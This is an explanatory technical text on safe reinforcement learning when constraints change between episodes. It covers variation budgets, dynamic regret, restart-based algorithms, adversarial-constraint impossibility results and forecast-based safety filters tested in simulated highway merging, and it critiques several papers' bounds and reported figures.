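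Barrier filters can recover from a violation. If a disturbance pushes the robot out of the safe set, $B$ becomes negative, and the same condition then requires it to rise. With $k = 0.5$ per second, a breach of 4 metres shrinks to at most 0.2 metres within six seconds, provided that some input satisfies the condition throughout. This helps if the robot has only driven too close to a wall, but not if it has already hit the wall.

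A fallback can guarantee safety only if the agent has secured it in advance. The agent needs a refuge that will stay safe for as long as it has to remain there, and a safe route that will still be open when the agent needs it. With a fixed safe set, SafeMDP's starting area can serve as a refuge, and the return test keeps a route open. For the lunar rover, a refuge might be a ridge that stays in sunlight for the whole mission. If the rover is 12 cells from the ridge, moves one cell per step and knows that shadow will cover its route from step 40, it must start back by step 28, even if every cell around it is still lit.

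## Constraints that change between episodes

A shield for a moving safe set needs a schedule of the changes, or at least a limit on how fast the set can move. Without either, an agent discovers a change only by acting. Suppose roadworks start overnight on a stretch where the vehicle usually goes fast. The next morning, the vehicle follows yesterday's policy and exceeds its cost limit. It could not have predicted the change from its past data. Guarantees for this kind of drift therefore usually bound the total violation over many episodes, while allowing some episodes to violate the constraint.

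### Measuring the change and the damage

Write $J_r^m(\pi)$ and $J_c^m(\pi)$ for the expected total reward and cost of a policy $\pi$ under the rewards, costs and dynamics of episode $m$. The limit for that episode is $d^m$, and $\pi_m$ is the policy the agent uses. A variation budget bounds how much the problem changes over all $M$ episodes. For costs, it is

$$
B_c = \sum_{m=2}^{M} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{s,a} \bigl| c_h^m(s,a) - c_h^{m-1}(s,a) \bigr|.
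$$

Similar sums measure the change in rewards and in transition probabilities, and $B$ is the total of all three. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) defines the budgets this way for finitely many states. Ding and Lavaei instead measure changes in the parameters of a linear model.

Suppose driving fast has a safety cost of 1 beside the roadworks and 0.2 elsewhere. Each time the roadworks move to a different stretch, two costs change by 0.8 each, which adds 1.6 to $B_c$. Twenty moves in 1,000 trips bring it to 32. The budget counts every change, including a return to earlier conditions. If the road alternates between wet and dry on every trip, $B$ keeps growing at the same rate, even though an agent that recognised the pattern would soon have nothing left to learn.

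Dynamic regret is the reward lost against the best permitted policy of each episode, $\pi^{\star,m}$:

$$
\mathrm{DR}(M) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl( J_r^m(\pi^{\star,m}) - J_r^m(\pi_m) \bigr).
$$

The comparison is demanding because $\pi^{\star,m}$ changes as soon as the problem does. But regret means little without the long-run violation, since a policy can lower its regret by exceeding the limit. For example, a vehicle with a limit of 3 that goes fast on all ten steps earns 10, which is 7 more than the best permitted policy, so its regret is negative. As before, the long-run violation is the sum of each episode's excess cost, now $J_c^m(\pi_m) - d^m$, or zero if the sum is negative. The aim is for both regret and violation to grow more slowly than $M$ (sublinearly), so that their averages per episode shrink towards zero.

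Ding and Lavaei also need a bound on the total change in the best policy from one episode to the next. A small change in the problem can alter the best policy completely. Suppose the vehicle may go fast on only one of two stretches. Going fast earns 0.50 on one and 0.51 on the other, and the two rewards swap after every trip. The reward budget grows by only 0.02 per trip, but the best policy reverses at both steps.

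### Restarting the learner

The algorithm that Ding and Lavaei propose, PROPD-PPO, combines a multiplier with regular restarts. In each episode it first adjusts the policy according to

$$
\pi_h^m(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_h^{m-1}(a \mid s)\, \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\,Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)\,]\bigr).
$$

Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are estimates of the reward and cost from step $h$ to the end of the episode if the agent takes action $a$, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose the vehicle currently goes fast half the time and $\alpha = 1$. A multiplier of 0.4 raises the probability of going fast to about 0.65, while a multiplier of 2 lowers it to about 0.27. The agent then runs the episode, moves the multiplier up or down in the usual way, and re-estimates $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ from recent data.

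The algorithm's estimates are optimistic. Where data are scarce, it assumes the highest reward and the lowest cost consistent with them, which draws the agent towards actions it has seldom tried. SLUCB-QVI, by contrast, allows only actions whose worst plausible cost is within the limit. Optimism speeds up learning, but it also leads the agent to take some actions before it knows how costly they are.

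Every $W$ episodes, PROPD-PPO discards its data, because measurements from before a change no longer apply. Every $L$ episodes, it also resets the policy to equal probabilities for all actions. This reset is necessary because the policy updates are multiplicative. If each of 100 updates multiplies the odds of going fast by $e^{0.1}$, the odds reach about 22,000 to 1. After a change, the agent would hardly ever try going slow, and it would take 100 opposite updates to bring the odds back to even. However, the reset can itself violate the safety constraint. A vehicle that chooses each speed with probability one half has an expected cost of 5 per trip, which would exceed a limit of 3.

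A longer restart interval makes the cost estimate less noisy but more out of date. Suppose the cost of going fast on some stretch drifts by 0.001 per trip, and a measurement from one trip has a standard deviation of 0.5. An average over $W$ trips then has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{W}$ and lags behind the true cost by about $0.001\,W/2$.

| Trips averaged | Noise | Lag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
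| 10 | 0.158 | 0.005 | 0.163 |
| 63 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.250 | 0.272 |

The sum is smallest at about 63 trips. In general, with noise $\sigma$ and drift $v$, the best interval is $(\sigma/v)^{2/3}$, and the error that remains is proportional to $v^{1/3}$. If a total change of $B$ is spread evenly over $M$ episodes, then $v = B/M$, and the errors of all the episodes add up to something proportional to

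$$
M \left( \frac{B}{M} \right)^{1/3} = B^{1/3} M^{2/3}.
$$

This rough calculation gives the same rate as Ding and Lavaei's theorem for finitely many states and actions. Their data interval is also proportional to the amount of change per episode raised to the power $-2/3$.

The algorithm restarts on a fixed schedule, so it handles sudden changes less well. If a cost jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through an interval of 100 trips, the average has reached only 0.5 by the end of the interval, when the algorithm discards it.

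### Two assumptions and their bounds

A multiplier that grows without limit would magnify every error in the cost estimates. Ding and Lavaei give two alternative assumptions that prevent this. With either one, their method also requires knowing the variation budgets for the whole run.

The first alternative requires every episode to have some policy whose expected cost is at least $\rho$ below the limit. This policy may differ between episodes, but the algorithm needs $\rho$ as an input. As with a fixed constraint, the margin bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The bound here is $H/\rho$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, so the algorithm can safely cap its multiplier at $2H/\rho$. For a vehicle with ten steps per episode and a margin of 3, the cap is about 6.7.

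The other alternative drops the margin and requires only that some policy can meet each limit, but the agent must know how much the costs and dynamics change within each restart interval. The algorithm uses this knowledge to lower its cost estimates a little further, so that old data don't make a permitted policy appear to break the limit. It also adds a term that pulls the multiplier back towards zero. Ding and Lavaei suggest this version for supply chains and energy systems, where demand forecasts are usually available. It also suits tasks in which only the reward drifts, such as chasing a moving target through a maze with fixed walls, because the constraint's local budgets are then zero.

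With strict feasibility and finitely many states $S$ and actions $A$, both the dynamic regret and the long-run violation are, with high probability, at most of order

$$
\frac{1}{\rho}\, |S|^{2/3} |A|^{1/3} H^{5/2}\, M^{2/3}\, (B + B_\star)^{1/3},
$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $B_\star$ is the total change in the best policy. With local budgets instead, the designer has to choose. At one end of the range regret grows as $M^{2/3}$ and violation as $M^{5/6}$, and at the other end both grow as $M^{3/4}$.

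The power $2/3$ describes how the bound grows in the long run and can be uninformative before that. The vehicle example has one state, two speeds, ten steps, a margin of 3 and a combined budget of 1. If the hidden constants are treated as 1, the bound on total regret after 1,000 trips is about 13,000, although no vehicle can lose more than 10 per trip, or 10,000 in all. The bound on the average falls to 1 per trip only after more than two million trips. If the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $M$. The bound then does too, so it no longer guarantees that average regret will fall.

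### When the amount of change is unknown

A designer who cannot predict the changes will rarely know their total size, called the budget. Ding and Lavaei left learning without a known budget as an open problem. Wei and colleagues solved it by adding a second layer of learning to Non-stationary Triple-Q, an algorithm that needs the budget. Non-stationary Triple-Q restarts like PROPD-PPO, but it is model-free, meaning that it stores estimates of values but not of transition probabilities. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, each table of values holds about 100,000 numbers, while a model would need 100 million.

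To work without a known budget, the method divides training into blocks and treats the choice of budget as a separate learning problem. At the start of each block, a higher-level algorithm picks a guess from a short list, runs Triple-Q with it for the whole block, and scores the result. Reward counts towards the score only if the block as a whole meets the constraint, and a small bonus for safety applies either way. Scoring reward alone would favour guesses that earn more by breaking the constraint, and scoring every violation as zero would not distinguish small violations from large ones. The method still needs strict feasibility and uses the feasibility margin to draw up its list of guesses.

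The table compares results for finitely many states. Its last column shows how many times more episodes it takes to cut the bound on average regret to a tenth with the same budget.

| Algorithm | Regret | Long-run violation | Episodes for a tenth of the average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known margin | $M^{2/3}$ | $M^{2/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Wei and colleagues, known budget | $M^{4/5}$ | 0 for large $M$ | 100,000 times |
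| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | $M^{8/9}$ | 0 for large $M$ | a billion times |

This method's guarantees are much weaker when the budget is unknown. For problems that are linear in known features, Wei and colleagues also describe a method that needs more computation but reduces both regret and violation to $M^{3/4}$ without requiring the budget.

The theorem for the known budget requires the number of episodes $M$ to be above an explicit minimum, which exceeds $10^{50}$ for the ten-step vehicle with a margin of 3. Constants in such proofs are often far from tight, so this doesn't mean that the algorithm fails in practice. In a small grid-world simulation, Wei and colleagues found that it learned quickly and met the constraint while the environment changed. Two older algorithms, one designed for unconstrained non-stationary problems and the other for constrained stationary ones, violated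 the constraint.

### What a long-run sum can hide

In a long-run sum, costs above the limit in some episodes can be cancelled by costs below it in others. With a limit of 3 per trip, two trips with expected costs of 6 and 0 therefore count as no violation. Similarly, the vehicle with the oscillating multiplier exceeds the limit by 7 on 300 of the 1,000 trips in its cycle, but its long-run violation is zero.

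Wei and colleagues' result of zero total violation depends on letting slack from later trips cancel earlier excess. Their algorithm aims for a slightly stricter limit than the real one. If the real limit is 3 and the vehicle aims for 2.9, each later trip at 2.9 adds 0.1 of slack, so 200 of these trips cancel an excess of 20 from early training.

A stricter measure counts only the episodes that exceed the limit:

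$$
\mathrm{V}_+(M) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl[ J_c^m(\pi_m) - d^m \bigr]_+ .
$$

This measure equals 3 for the two trips above and 2,100 for the oscillating vehicle. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) use it in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* because avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. The rewards in their setting are adversarial, meaning that the paper assumes nothing about how they change between episodes. The guarantee must therefore hold for the worst possible sequence, whether or not an actual opponent chooses it. The constraints are stochastic, meaning that each episode's costs are random draws from one fixed distribution that the agent doesn't know, so the expected costs stay the same across episodes.

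The guarantees then depend on which safe policies exist and whether the agent knows one. If some policy meets the limit, the paper's first algorithm keeps both regret and $\mathrm{V}_+$ sublinear. If some policy meets it with a margin, another algorithm bounds $\mathrm{V}_+$ by a constant, however long training lasts. If the agent knows such a policy from the start, a third algorithm, S-OPS, keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability.

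S-OPS does this by choosing at random between a known policy and a new one before each episode. Suppose the limit is 3, the known policy has an expected cost of 1, and the new policy's expected cost could be as high as 7 on the available evidence. The agent uses the known policy with probability $(7-3)/(7-1) = 2/3$ and the new one otherwise, so the expected cost is at most $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 7 = 3$. As data accumulate, the upper estimate for the new policy may fall, and the agent can use it more often. $\mathrm{V}_+$ stops costs in different episodes from offsetting each other, but it still averages over the random choice of policy within each episode. The vehicle may therefore follow a policy with an expected cost of 7 on a third of its trips without adding anything to $\mathrm{V}_+$.

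A known safe policy with little margin makes this approach slow, because the agent must fall back on it most of the time. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, keep the same setting, with adversarial rewards and stochastic constraints, and have the agent look for a better fallback first. Let $\rho_0$ be the margin of the policy it knows and $\rho$ the largest margin that any policy has. Their algorithm finds a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$, without breaking the expected limit on the way, and then uses that policy as the fallback. Its regret is of order

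$$
\frac{\sqrt{M}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\rho_0\,\rho},
$$

and they prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can do better in its dependence on $M$, $\rho_0$ and $\rho$, apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 episodes, $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho = 3$, the formula gives about 37. The original bound for S-OPS gives 10,000 for the same values, and a sharper analysis by Zuo and Stradi brings that down to 1,000. These figures leave out the size of the problem, so only their ratios are meaningful.

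### Why adversarial constraints are harder

When the constraint has a fixed average, the set of permitted policies does not change, and an agent can learn it increasingly precisely. Adversarial constraints have no fixed average to learn, and Shie Mannor, John Tsitsiklis and Jia Yuan Yu proved in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation under them. This result depends on the benchmark the agent is compared with, which Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* as the best single policy that meets the constraints on average over all episodes.

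A vehicle with two routes can show the conflict. It makes 1,200 trips, each by either a short cut, with reward 1, or a detour, with reward 0 and cost 0. The average cost per trip must not exceed 3. The short cut has a cost of 6 on each of the first 600 trips. The remaining 600 trips follow one of two scenarios.

| | Short cut, trips 1–600 | Short cut, trips 601–1,200 | Best single policy | Its reward |
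|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 6 | 0 | Short cut on every trip | 1,200 |
| Future B | 6 | 3 | Short cut on two trips in three | 800 |

Both policies in the table have an average cost of exactly 3. The vehicle must complete the first 600 trips without being able to determine which future will occur.

If it takes the short cut on all of the first 600 trips, it does as well as possible in future A. In future B, however, it has used 3,600 units of cost, the whole allowance for 1,200 trips, so it must take the detour from then on and finishes with 600, 200 short of the benchmark. If it takes the short cut on only 400 of the first 600 trips, it can match the benchmark in future B, but in future A it gets at most $400 + 600 = 1{,}000$, again 200 short. The best compromise is to take 500 short cuts in the first half, which leaves it 100 short in either future. Exceeding the allowance could reduce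 the shortfall, but only by violating the constraint. With twice as many trips, all these numbers double, so at least one of regret and violation must grow in proportion to the number of trips.

In this example, the benchmark takes the short cut at a cost of 6, twice the limit, because the short cut will later have a cost of zero. The vehicle cannot match this benchmark, even though the rewards never change, the detour is always 3 below the limit, violations on one trip may be offset on another, and the cost of the short cut changes only once.

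Other benchmarks don't have this foresight:

| Benchmark | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, limit met on average | 1,200 | 800 |
| One policy, limit met on every trip | 600 | 600 |
| The best permitted policy of each trip | 900 | 900 |

The last row shows the benchmark used in dynamic regret. It takes the short cut half the time at first and always after the change. A vehicle that notices the change soon after it happens can come close to this benchmark. Ding and Lavaei's guarantee does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because a single switch needs only a small variation budget and their benchmark cannot use slack in later episodes to exceed the limit in earlier ones.

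The middle row is the alternative that Stradi and colleagues propose in the best-of-both-worlds paper. If the single comparison policy must meet the constraint in every episode, and some policy does so with a large enough margin, their algorithm keeps both regret and long-run violation at order $\sqrt{M}$, even when rewards and constraints are both adversarial. (The paper says the set of policies that meet the constraint on average is smaller than the set that meet it in every episode. It is actually larger, because a policy that meets the constraint in every episode also meets it on average.) The drawback is that one bad episode can lower the benchmark for all the others. If the short cut costs 10 on a single icy trip, a fixed policy may take it with probability at most 0.3 on any trip, and the benchmark drops to 360.

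### Settling for a fraction of the best reward

A designer can also keep the demanding benchmark and ask for only part of its reward. Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, give what they describe as the first guarantees for CMDPs with adversarial constraints. The rewards may be adversarial too. Their algorithm keeps the long-run violation at order $\sqrt{M}$ and earns at least about a fraction

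$$
\frac{\rho}{H + \rho}
$$

of the benchmark's reward. The margin $\rho$ is stricter here than in dynamic regret, because one and the same policy must stay $\rho$ below the limit in every episode.

The fraction above comes from a mixture that uses the benchmark policy with probability $p$ and the cautious policy otherwise. If no step costs more than 1, the benchmark policy exceeds the limit by at most $H$ in any episode, while the cautious one stays at least $\rho$ below it. The mixture therefore meets the limit in every episode if $pH \le (1-p)\rho$, and the fraction is the largest such $p$. An algorithm that competes with this mixture no longer has to guess how the constraints will change. In future A, where the short cut is never more than 3 over the limit and the detour is 3 below it, the mixture takes the short cut half the time and earns 600 of the 1,200.

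For a ten-step vehicle with a margin of 3, the guaranteed fraction is only $3/13$, or 23%, in the worst case. The algorithm runs the same way whether the constraints are stochastic or adversarial. If they are stochastic and the margin is large enough, it achieves regret and violation of order $\sqrt{M}$ against the full benchmark, so Germano and colleagues describe it as "best of both worlds". It doesn't require $\rho$ as an input either. Earlier methods used the margin to cap the multiplier, but Germano and colleagues prove that theirs stays bounded without a cap, because both the policy and the multiplier perform well over every stretch of consecutive episodes, not just over the whole run.

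Their algorithm has two practical weaknesses. After each episode, it needs the rewards and costs of all actions in all states, so a vehicle that went slow would also need data on the cost of going fast. It also solves an optimisation problem over occupation measures each episode. Stradi and colleagues avoid both weaknesses with an algorithm that uses only what it observes along the path it takes, updates the policy state by state, and has guarantees of the same order.

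The guarantees have large constants, and both papers require the margin to exceed a threshold that shrinks only as $M^{-1/8}$. For the ten-step vehicle with a margin of 3 and a single constraint, the guarantee for adversarial constraints starts to apply after about 2.4 billion trips in the version with full information and about 2.4 trillion in the other. Both papers also measure the signed sum, so costs of 6 and 0 still count as no violation.

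### Guarantees that weaken with the amount of change

Real constraints usually change, but not arbitrarily. A guarantee that drops to 23% of the reward as soon as the constraint moves slightly is too weak for most of these cases. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) instead seek bounds that worsen gradually. They study multi-armed bandits, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and no state carries over between rounds. Both the rewards (written as losses) and the constraints may be adversarial.

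For each constraint, they measure change by the distance from the nearest constraint that never changes:

$$
C = \min_{g} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert g^m - g \rVert_1 ,
$$

where $g^m$ lists the expected excess cost of each option in round $m$. With several constraints, the largest value counts. This is not the same as a variation budget. Suppose one option's excess changes by 1. If it changes once, halfway through 1,200 rounds, the variation is 1 but $C$ is 600, because any fixed value is wrong by a total of 600. If it is unusual in 10 isolated rounds and normal otherwise, the variation is 20 and $C$ is 10. Restarts therefore suit lasting changes that come rarely, and bounds in terms of $C$ suit brief disturbances of a constraint that otherwise holds.

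If the agent sees the outcome of every option after each round, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues achieves regret and $\mathrm{V}_+$ both of order $\sqrt{M} + C$, without knowing $C$. This holds for the same demanding benchmark as in the impossibility theorem, and violations cannot cancel. In the worst case, as in the example with the two routes, $C$ grows in proportion to $M$ and the bound becomes vacuous, so the result does not contradict the theorem.

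The proof is difficult because the best policy on average, which serves as the benchmark, may break the constraint in many individual rounds. An algorithm that rules out everything that has looked unsafe so far may therefore rule out the benchmark. Stradi and colleagues let the set of allowed choices change from round to round and use a learning rule that recovers quickly when the benchmark leaves the set and returns.

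An earlier algorithm by Stradi and others (2025) has bounds of the same form for full CMDPs in which both rewards and constraints change. According to the bandit paper by Stradi and colleagues, $C$ in those bounds also counts changes in the rewards, so they guarantee nothing when the rewards are adversarial, even if the constraints never change. The algorithm also needs a master procedure that runs several copies with different guesses of $C$ and chooses among them. The bandit paper's bounds depend only on changes in the constraints. They cover bandits rather than full CMDPs, but Stradi and colleagues argue that unknown constraints require essentially the same treatment in both settings.

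The guarantee becomes weaker if the agent sees only the cost of the option it chose. Violation stays at order $\sqrt{M} + C$, but regret rises to order $\sqrt{M} + C\sqrt{M}$. With 10,000 rounds and $C = 100$, the violation bound is about 200 and the regret bound is 10,100, which is more than the agent could lose. A designer who expects this much disturbance can have the agent explore longer at the start, choosing all options equally often for about $M^{3/4}$ rounds instead of $\sqrt{M}$. The regret bound then falls to about 2,000 and the violation bound rises to about 1,100. Much of that violation can come from the exploration, because the agent ignores safety when choosing options for roughly the first 1,000 rounds.

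## Detecting and forecasting changes in what is safe

Worst-case bounds are weak because they assume nothing about how conditions will change. But many changes leave traces or follow patterns. Wheels slip a little on ice before a car skids, and traffic thickens at about the same time each day. An agent can use such evidence to estimate the current conditions, which researchers call the context, and adjust its policy or its limits. It can also try to forecast the next context.

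### Reacting and forecasting

The car in the earlier example brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 2 on ice. In fog, it must be able to stop within the 25 metres it can see, so it can safely drive at up to 20 metres per second on the dry road but only 10 on ice. If it reaches the ice at 20, it needs 75 metres to slow to 10, even if it detects the ice instantly. Over that stretch, it could not stop in time for an obstacle that came into view. Better detection would not prevent this, but a forecast would let the car slow to 10 before it reaches the ice, which takes less than 19 metres on the dry road.

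Tomashevskiy's survey sorts methods partly by this difference. Some keep the agent where conditions are familiar, some update the policy as data come in, and some infer the context. Of these, only the last group predicts how the context will change.

*Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu et al., 2021) presents an early method that infers the context. In one example, a robot must hand medicine to a patient without touching them, so it has to infer how that patient tends to move. The dynamics change only between episodes, and the agent knows the safe set in advance. It predicts each next state using a fixed model plus a learned correction that depends on what it has seen so far in the episode. The agent then simulates many action sequences, heavily penalises any with too high a chance of leaving the safe set, and takes the first action of the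 best one. It applies the same penalty to sequences that the fixed model alone predicts are unsafe, which gives some protection while the correction is still poor. But at the start of an episode the agent has no data about the new conditions, so it can only react to them.

### LILAC+

LILAC+, published in May 2026, adds forecasts and uses them to change the constraint itself. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a driving version in which the context consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. A predictor counts how often one context has followed another and forecasts the most likely sequence, with a bias towards no change.

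The forecast affects three constraints. The first sets thresholds such as the minimum gap to the car in front, which can grow when the predictor expects denser traffic. The second becomes stricter when conditions are about to change faster than the agent can adapt. The third sets a cost limit for each step, starting from an equal share of the remaining budget. A shield replaces any action that violates one of these constraints.

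To compare the two speeds, let $\hat z_h$ be the estimated context at step $h$, $\hat z_{h+n}$ the forecast for $n$ steps later, and $D$ a distance between contexts. The ratio is

$$
\xi_h = \frac{v_{\text{need}}}{v_{\text{can}}}, \qquad v_{\text{need}} = \frac{D(\hat z_{h+n}, \hat z_h)}{n},
$$

where $v_{\text{can}}$ is the fastest change the agent can handle safely. (The formula in the paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) With remaining budget $b_h$, an episode of $H$ steps, a predicted risk level $R$ and chosen weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the cost limit is about

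$$
\ell_h = \frac{b_h}{H-h+1} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + w_1 R + w_2\,[\xi_h - 1]_+}.
$$

Suppose traffic density, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2 now, and the predictor forecasts 0.8 in ten steps. The agent must then adapt at 0.06 per step. If it can adapt at only 0.04 per step, the ratio of the required rate to the achievable rate is 1.5. With a remaining budget of 3 and six steps left, an equal share is 0.5 per step. If the risk level is 0.5 and both weights are 1, the limit falls to $0.5/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25$. If the forecast density were only 0.5, the ratio would be 0.75, and the limit at the same risk level would be about 0.33 because only the risk term would reduce it.

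The weak point is $v_{\text{can}}$, which LILAC+ takes from the largest recent change after which the vehicle returned to permitted actions without an emergency fallback. One lucky recovery can therefore make the agent overestimate how much change it can handle. The paper also defines $v_{\text{can}}$ as the size of a change, whereas $v_{\text{need}}$ is a speed, so their ratio makes sense only if the designer divides the size by the time the change took.

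*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* uses more evidence to estimate the agent's capacity. It collects the changes after which violations stayed below a tolerated rate and takes a chosen quantile of their sizes. Choosing a lower quantile makes the agent intervene earlier. But the calculation leaves out failures, so if the agent recovers from only half the changes of a certain size, the successes still raise the estimate.

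In ten runs of a simulated merging task, this method cut the share of unsafe steps from 6.9% to 4.4% in the first 1,000 steps after a change, and from 7.0% to 4.0% between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change. But conditions changed with probability one half at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. The test therefore shows that the method was safer overall, but not that the agent recovered faster from a change. The paper mentions this overlap but does not fully report task reward.

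### Forecasting the clearance

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, September 2026) proposed a method that learns more of the constraint from data. The designer supplies only the goal of avoiding collisions, a formula for the safe distance and a safety margin. The context stays fixed within an episode and may change between episodes.

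A neural network converts a short stretch of driving at the start of the episode into a list of numbers that summarises the context. It is trained to produce summaries that help predict the next state and are similar across different stretches of the same episode. A second network forecasts the contexts of later episodes and estimates the uncertainty of its forecasts.

Such networks can be overconfident, so the method corrects their margins with conformal prediction, which sets margins from the sizes of past errors. Suppose the network forecasts a density of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If its errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a 95% range would be about 0.4 to 0.8. But if a margin of 2.5 predicted standard deviations was needed to cover 95 of the last 100 errors, the method uses 0.35 to 0.85.

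A third network predicts the clearance, the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. If the safe distance is 5 metres plus one second of travel, a car at 20 metres per second with a vehicle 32 metres away has a clearance of 7 metres. The network predicts a low quantile of the clearance instead of its average. If the 5% quantile is 1.2 metres, the clearance should fall below 1.2 metres in only one case out of 20. To learn the 5% quantile, the network trains with a penalty 19 times larger for overestimating the clearance than for underestimating it by the same amount.

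Finally, a filter samples action sequences and predicts where each would take the car. It keeps a sequence only if the low quantile stays above the safety margin at each of the next $n$ steps for every context in the forecast range, though in practice it checks only a few contexts on the edge of that range. Among the sequences that pass, it picks the one with the best progress and smoothness and carries out its first action. If none passes, the car takes a cautious action, such as braking in its lane.

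### What the probability guarantee needs

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the true context lies outside the forecast range, and $q$ the chance that the clearance falls below its predicted quantile at a given step. By the union bound, the clearance stays above the margin for all $n$ steps with probability at least

$$
1 - \alpha - nq.
$$

With $n = 10$ and both error rates at 5%, the guaranteed probability of avoiding a violation is only 45%. To raise it to 95%, a designer could set $\alpha$ to 2.5% and $q$ to 0.25%. Even then, the upper bound on the probability of a violation grows by 5 percentage points every ten steps and reaches 100% after 200 steps.

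The proof makes three assumptions:

- The forecast range contains the true context with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
- For every context in the range, the clearance is at least its predicted quantile with probability at least $1-q$ at each step.
- The filter always finds an action sequence that passes.

All three assumptions can fail. Standard conformal prediction requires past and future errors to be interchangeable, which they are not when a new kind of change occurs. The method also checks its forecasts against the first network's later estimates rather than the true conditions, so it will not detect consistent errors in those estimates. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because the filter selects sequences that look safe, which favours those whose clearance it has overestimated. The third does not cover cases in which the car has to use its fallback.

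The theorem also does not cover the algorithm as written. It applies to a filter that uses the range for the current episode's context, but the algorithm checks the clearance $k$ *steps* ahead against the context forecast for $k$ *episodes* ahead, even though the context does not change within an episode.

### Tests in simulated traffic

Both methods were tested on a highway-merging task in the simulator highway-env. For LILAC+, Tomashevskiy reports results under strong changes in conditions, averaged over 30 runs with 10 random seeds.

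| Method | Unsafe steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraint | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The fixed constraint removed 97% of the unsafe steps. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the rest but reduced the remaining reward by 8%. A stricter fixed constraint might have done as well, but the comparison did not include one. LILAC+ received the traffic conditions from the simulator, so the experiment did not test whether it can infer them.

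The reported standard deviation of 0.01 across runs for the figure of 1.55 is also odd, because whole numbers that average 1.55 have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. Either each run's figure is itself an average, which the paper does not say, or the reported standard deviation is wrong.

Tests of the forecasting method used two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, with three random seeds each. Without the filter, about 5.5% of episodes ended in collision under constant conditions, assuming the collision rate counts episodes. When conditions had a 50% chance of changing after each episode, the rate rose to 19.1% for DQN and 16.6% for PPO. With the filter, it stayed below 1% in every setting, and reward was higher in eight of the ten comparisons. The next table shows what each part of the method contributed when conditions had a 30% chance of changing after each episode.

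| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Current context only | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecasts without conformal margins | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Forecasting by itself made little difference, and with so few runs the drop from 2.74% to 2.03% could be chance. The conformal margins appear to have mattered much more. Under constant conditions, where there was no change to forecast, the full method still cut collisions from about 5.5% to 0.2%. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from simply having a cautious filter.

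The filter also reduced collisions on three other road layouts, from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection, from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack, and apparently from 14.76% to 1.88% on a highway. The paper lists the highway figures as 11.76% and 0.34%, but these are exactly the averages of its merging results, so the rows for merging and highway seem to be swapped.

This evidence is preliminary. Chen and colleagues presented their method at a robotics conference, but the papers on LILAC+, adjustment speed and forecasting are preprints with no peer-reviewed venue listed. All three have the same author and rely mainly on the same merging task. In these tests, the experimenter chose which traffic features could change and how often. Real roads also change in ways that nobody listed in advance, such as when a new junction opens or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle appears. Good results on several simulated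 layouts show some ability to generalise, but they don't measure the collision rate in real traffic.

### Whether agents forget what was safe

An agent that adapts to new conditions may lose what it learned under old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. After a summer on dry roads, a vehicle might have to relearn winter driving, and break its limits while doing so. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, a preprint from April, studied this in three simulated environments:

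- A two-legged running robot must stay below 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses a leg or gets one back.
- A four-legged robot must stay below 2.62 metres per second. It loses and regains two legs at a time.
- A robot arm must close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in its way. The task changes every two million steps, and the sequence runs twice.

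The safety rule stays the same in each environment, so these experiments test whether an agent keeps obeying a stationary constraint when its body or task changes.

The study compared eight methods. PPO ignores cost. CPO limits cost in each policy update, while PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID use a plain and a PID-controlled multiplier. Experience replay mixes old data into training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalises changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks:

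$$
\sum_i \frac{w}{2}\, F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^\star)^2.
$$

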